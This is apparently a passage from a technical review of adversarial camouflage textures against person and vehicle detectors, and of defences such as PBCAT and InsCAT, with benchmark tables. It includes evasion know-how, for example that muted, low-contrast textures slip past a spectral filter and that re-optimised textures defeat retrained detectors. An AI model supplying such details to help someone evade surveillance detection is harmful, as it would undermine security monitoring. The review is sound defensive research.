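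Larger models with more varied training may be harder to fool. Lou and colleagues optimised R-PGA's vehicle texture against YOLOv3, then tested it on two models they describe as vision foundation models. DINO is a large transformer-based detector, and GLIP was trained on images paired with text and can detect objects from a text description. The table shows AP in the CARLA simulator for these two models and, for comparison, two of the smaller detectors.

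| Detector | Plain car | R-PGA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 0.525 | 0.023 |
| PVT | 0.731 | 0.252 |
| DINO | 0.899 | 0.742 |
| GLIP | 0.939 | 0.675 |

R-PGA removed about 96% of YOLOv3's AP but only 17% of DINO's and 28% of GLIP's. A transformer alone isn't enough to resist the texture, since PVT also uses one and lost about two thirds of its AP. DINO and GLIP were much better than YOLOv3 at detecting the plain car, including from steep angles, so they can probably lose more of the evidence to a texture and still detect the car. Their backbones and training data may also have less in common with YOLOv3's. Lou and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They also didn't optimise a texture against DINO or GLIP, so the results show that this texture transfers poorly to them but don't show whether they are hard to attack directly.

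Results on GLIP also only partly indicate how today's general-purpose vision-language models would respond. Liang, Luo and Yuan tested one such model, Qwen3-VL-2B, but with digital patches instead of textures that cover a whole object.

### Training a detector on attacked images

The operator of a detector can respond with adversarial training, which means attacking the detector during training and teaching it the right answer anyway. The standard objective is

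$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the detector $f_\theta$, $x$ is a training image, $y$ is the set of correct boxes and labels, and $L$ measures the detector's error. The inner maximisation searches an allowed set $B$ for the change $\delta$ that increases this error the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the detector still locates and labels objects correctly in the altered image.

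The choice of $B$ largely determines what the detector learns to resist. The most common choice lets the attack change every pixel in the image, but only by an amount people would barely notice, such as 4 brightness levels out of 255. An adversarial texture makes much larger changes that are limited to the object.

Detectors could be trained on adversarial textures, but generating new ones at every training step would be far too slow with AdvCaT, whose optimisation takes 600 passes through its data. Using a ready-made collection of textures would be faster, but the detector might learn to handle only those. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a defence against patches, reports that conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches in this way.

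### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tried to get resistance to textures without training on any. They belong to the Tsinghua group that made AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Their method, Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training, combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. It prepares each image from COCO as follows:

1. For each labelled object, it adds a square patch with a probability of one half, at a random position that is usually near the centre of the object's box.
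2. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most damage.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 brightness levels, in the direction that increases the detector's error.
4. It adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch is 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box. The strong changes therefore affect a tenth of the box. The random position matters because the detector could use a patch in a fixed place to work out where the edges of the box are.

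Ordinary adversarial training needs many extra gradient calculations to find a good $\delta$. PBCAT uses each gradient calculation both to update the detector's weights and to strengthen the patch and noise. It repeats each batch of images eight times so the attack can build up over several steps. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that uses only faint noise.

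### How well PBCAT resists textures

Li and colleagues re-optimised every patch and texture against each defended detector, with full access to it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test than reusing a texture made for an ordinary detector. The table shows the AP of Faster R-CNN, out of 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Photos" are pictures of pedestrians, and "rendered" pictures show a 3D person in front of a photographed background. "Thys patch" is Thys and colleagues' method.

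| Training | Photos, no attack | Photos, Thys patch | Rendered, no attack | Rendered, AdvTexture | Rendered, AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT recovered well over half of the detector's accuracy against both textures, though a gap of more than 30 points remained. Li and colleagues also tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which try to find and hide a patch or suppress its effect inside the network. None reached an AP above 6.0 against either texture.

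The AP figures may understate how often a detector trained with PBCAT would alert a guard, because AdvTexture tends to make detectors draw boxes that are too small to count at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Results at a threshold of 0.1 would show how many of the remaining failures are people the detector missed entirely.

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against textures, with an AP of 1.6 for AdvTexture and 0.8 for AdvCaT. Adding the faint noise raised these to 24.9 and 19.5, still worse than the earlier method achieved with noise alone. Square patches therefore seem to have been a hindrance until Li and colleagues selected the most damaging parts of them, which raised the AP for AdvTexture to 63.3 in this comparison (the main results give 60.2 for what appears to be the same model). In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut the AP for AdvTexture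 from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

PBCAT protected other detectors unevenly. FCOS trained with PBCAT had an AP of 55.1 against AdvTexture but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an AP of 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. A good result on one detector and one texture is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

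### The cost in ordinary accuracy

PBCAT lowered AP on the unaltered photographs by only 0.8 points and raised it by 6.1 points on the rendered pictures. But even the ordinary detector is close to perfect on those photographs, so a harder test may show a larger drop. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined the earlier noise-only training with a filter and report that AP over all of COCO fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

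Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images much more for YOLO detectors. *PBCAT* reports that successful adversarial training needs a backbone that has already been adversarially trained, and that none was available for YOLO, so Li and colleagues left YOLO out. Zhang and colleagues, from the same Tsinghua group, replaced YOLOv8's backbone with ResNet-50 and trained the detector with faint noise. Its AP was only 66.25 on unaltered pedestrian photographs, on which Faster R-CNN scores about 96.

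### Why muted camouflage is harder to filter out

Zhang and colleagues' filter looks for unusually strong contrast at several scales and blurs those areas before the detector processes the image. At the finest scale, one of its measures for a block of two by two pixels is

$$D=\frac{\lvert a+b-c-d\rvert}{2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the brightnesses of the upper pixels and $c$ and $d$ those of the lower ones. If the upper pixels are at 0.9 and the lower ones at 0.3, $D$ is 0.6, far above the threshold of 0.17. With muted brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.35, $D$ is 0.1 and the filter leaves the block alone. (The filter also averages over neighbouring blocks.) An attacker can avoid the filter by keeping contrast low, but adversarial training is meant to make the detector resist weak patterns of this kind.

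Zhang and colleagues also re-optimised the textures against the complete defence. Adding the filter to an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN raised its AP from 29.08 to 70.08 against AdvTexture, but only from 39.59 to 54.64 against AdvCaT. They note that AdvCaT's four camouflage colours limit its contrast. Restricting the colours to make clothes look ordinary to people can therefore also make the texture harder to filter out.

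### InsCAT and the texture shortcut

If the textures used in adversarial training appear only on people, the detector may learn to treat the texture itself as a sign of a person. It would then do well in a test with people in adversarial clothes, but might report a person when the same cloth hangs on a washing line. An attacker could use this to cause false alarms.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on AdvTiles, call this a patch texture shortcut in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*. Their training method, InsCAT, compares examples of a person in an adversarial texture, a matching person without it, and the texture with no person. It trains the detector to give the two people similar internal features and to keep the textured person's features different from those of the texture alone. The detector then has to rely on what the two people have in common.

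This is a form of contrastive training, which in its common form minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between features that should match, $s^-$ is the similarity between features that should differ, and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose a textured person has a similarity of 0.8 to the matching person and 0.7 to the texture alone. With $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

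On texture-only images, InsCAT had a false-positive rate of 7.3%, compared with 46.9% for AT-Mix, another form of adversarial training. It also detected people better, with an average AP of 82.3% against eight textures rendered into street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, 11.1 points above the best competing method. In physical tests with printed garments, its false-positive rate was 1.8% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6%.

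A detector trained with PBCAT could learn the same shortcut, since PBCAT always places its strong patches on labelled objects. The risk may be smaller because those objects belong to 80 classes and half of the objects get no patch.

### Old clothes against a new detector

Huang and colleagues describe their eight test textures as "independently generated", which suggests they didn't re-optimise the textures against the finished InsCAT detector. If so, the 82.3% measures how well InsCAT resists existing textures, and isn't comparable with PBCAT's 60.2 and 56.4. Someone with access to the trained detector might find a texture that works much better against it.

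PBCAT's physical test has the same limitation. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and it found the wearers in most frames. Those clothes predate PBCAT, so the test shows that retraining a detector can make existing adversarial clothes much less useful, but it doesn't show how well clothes optimised against the retrained detector would work. Li and colleagues argue that their digital tests are enough because textures usually become less effective when printed. That is reasonable for a re-optimised texture, provided the simulation resembles the conditions in which people would wear it.

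Testing a defence with patches made for another detector can make it look considerably stronger than it is. A Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT had APs of 90.9 and 86.3 against two kinds of patch made for an ordinary detector, but 77.6 against a Thys patch re-optimised for it. Some of that difference may come from the types of patch used. A cleaner comparison uses the Thys method throughout, on three detectors that Li and colleagues trained with PBCAT. In all six pairings, a patch made for one of the other detectors lowered AP by 3 to 22 points less than a patch made for the detector under attack.
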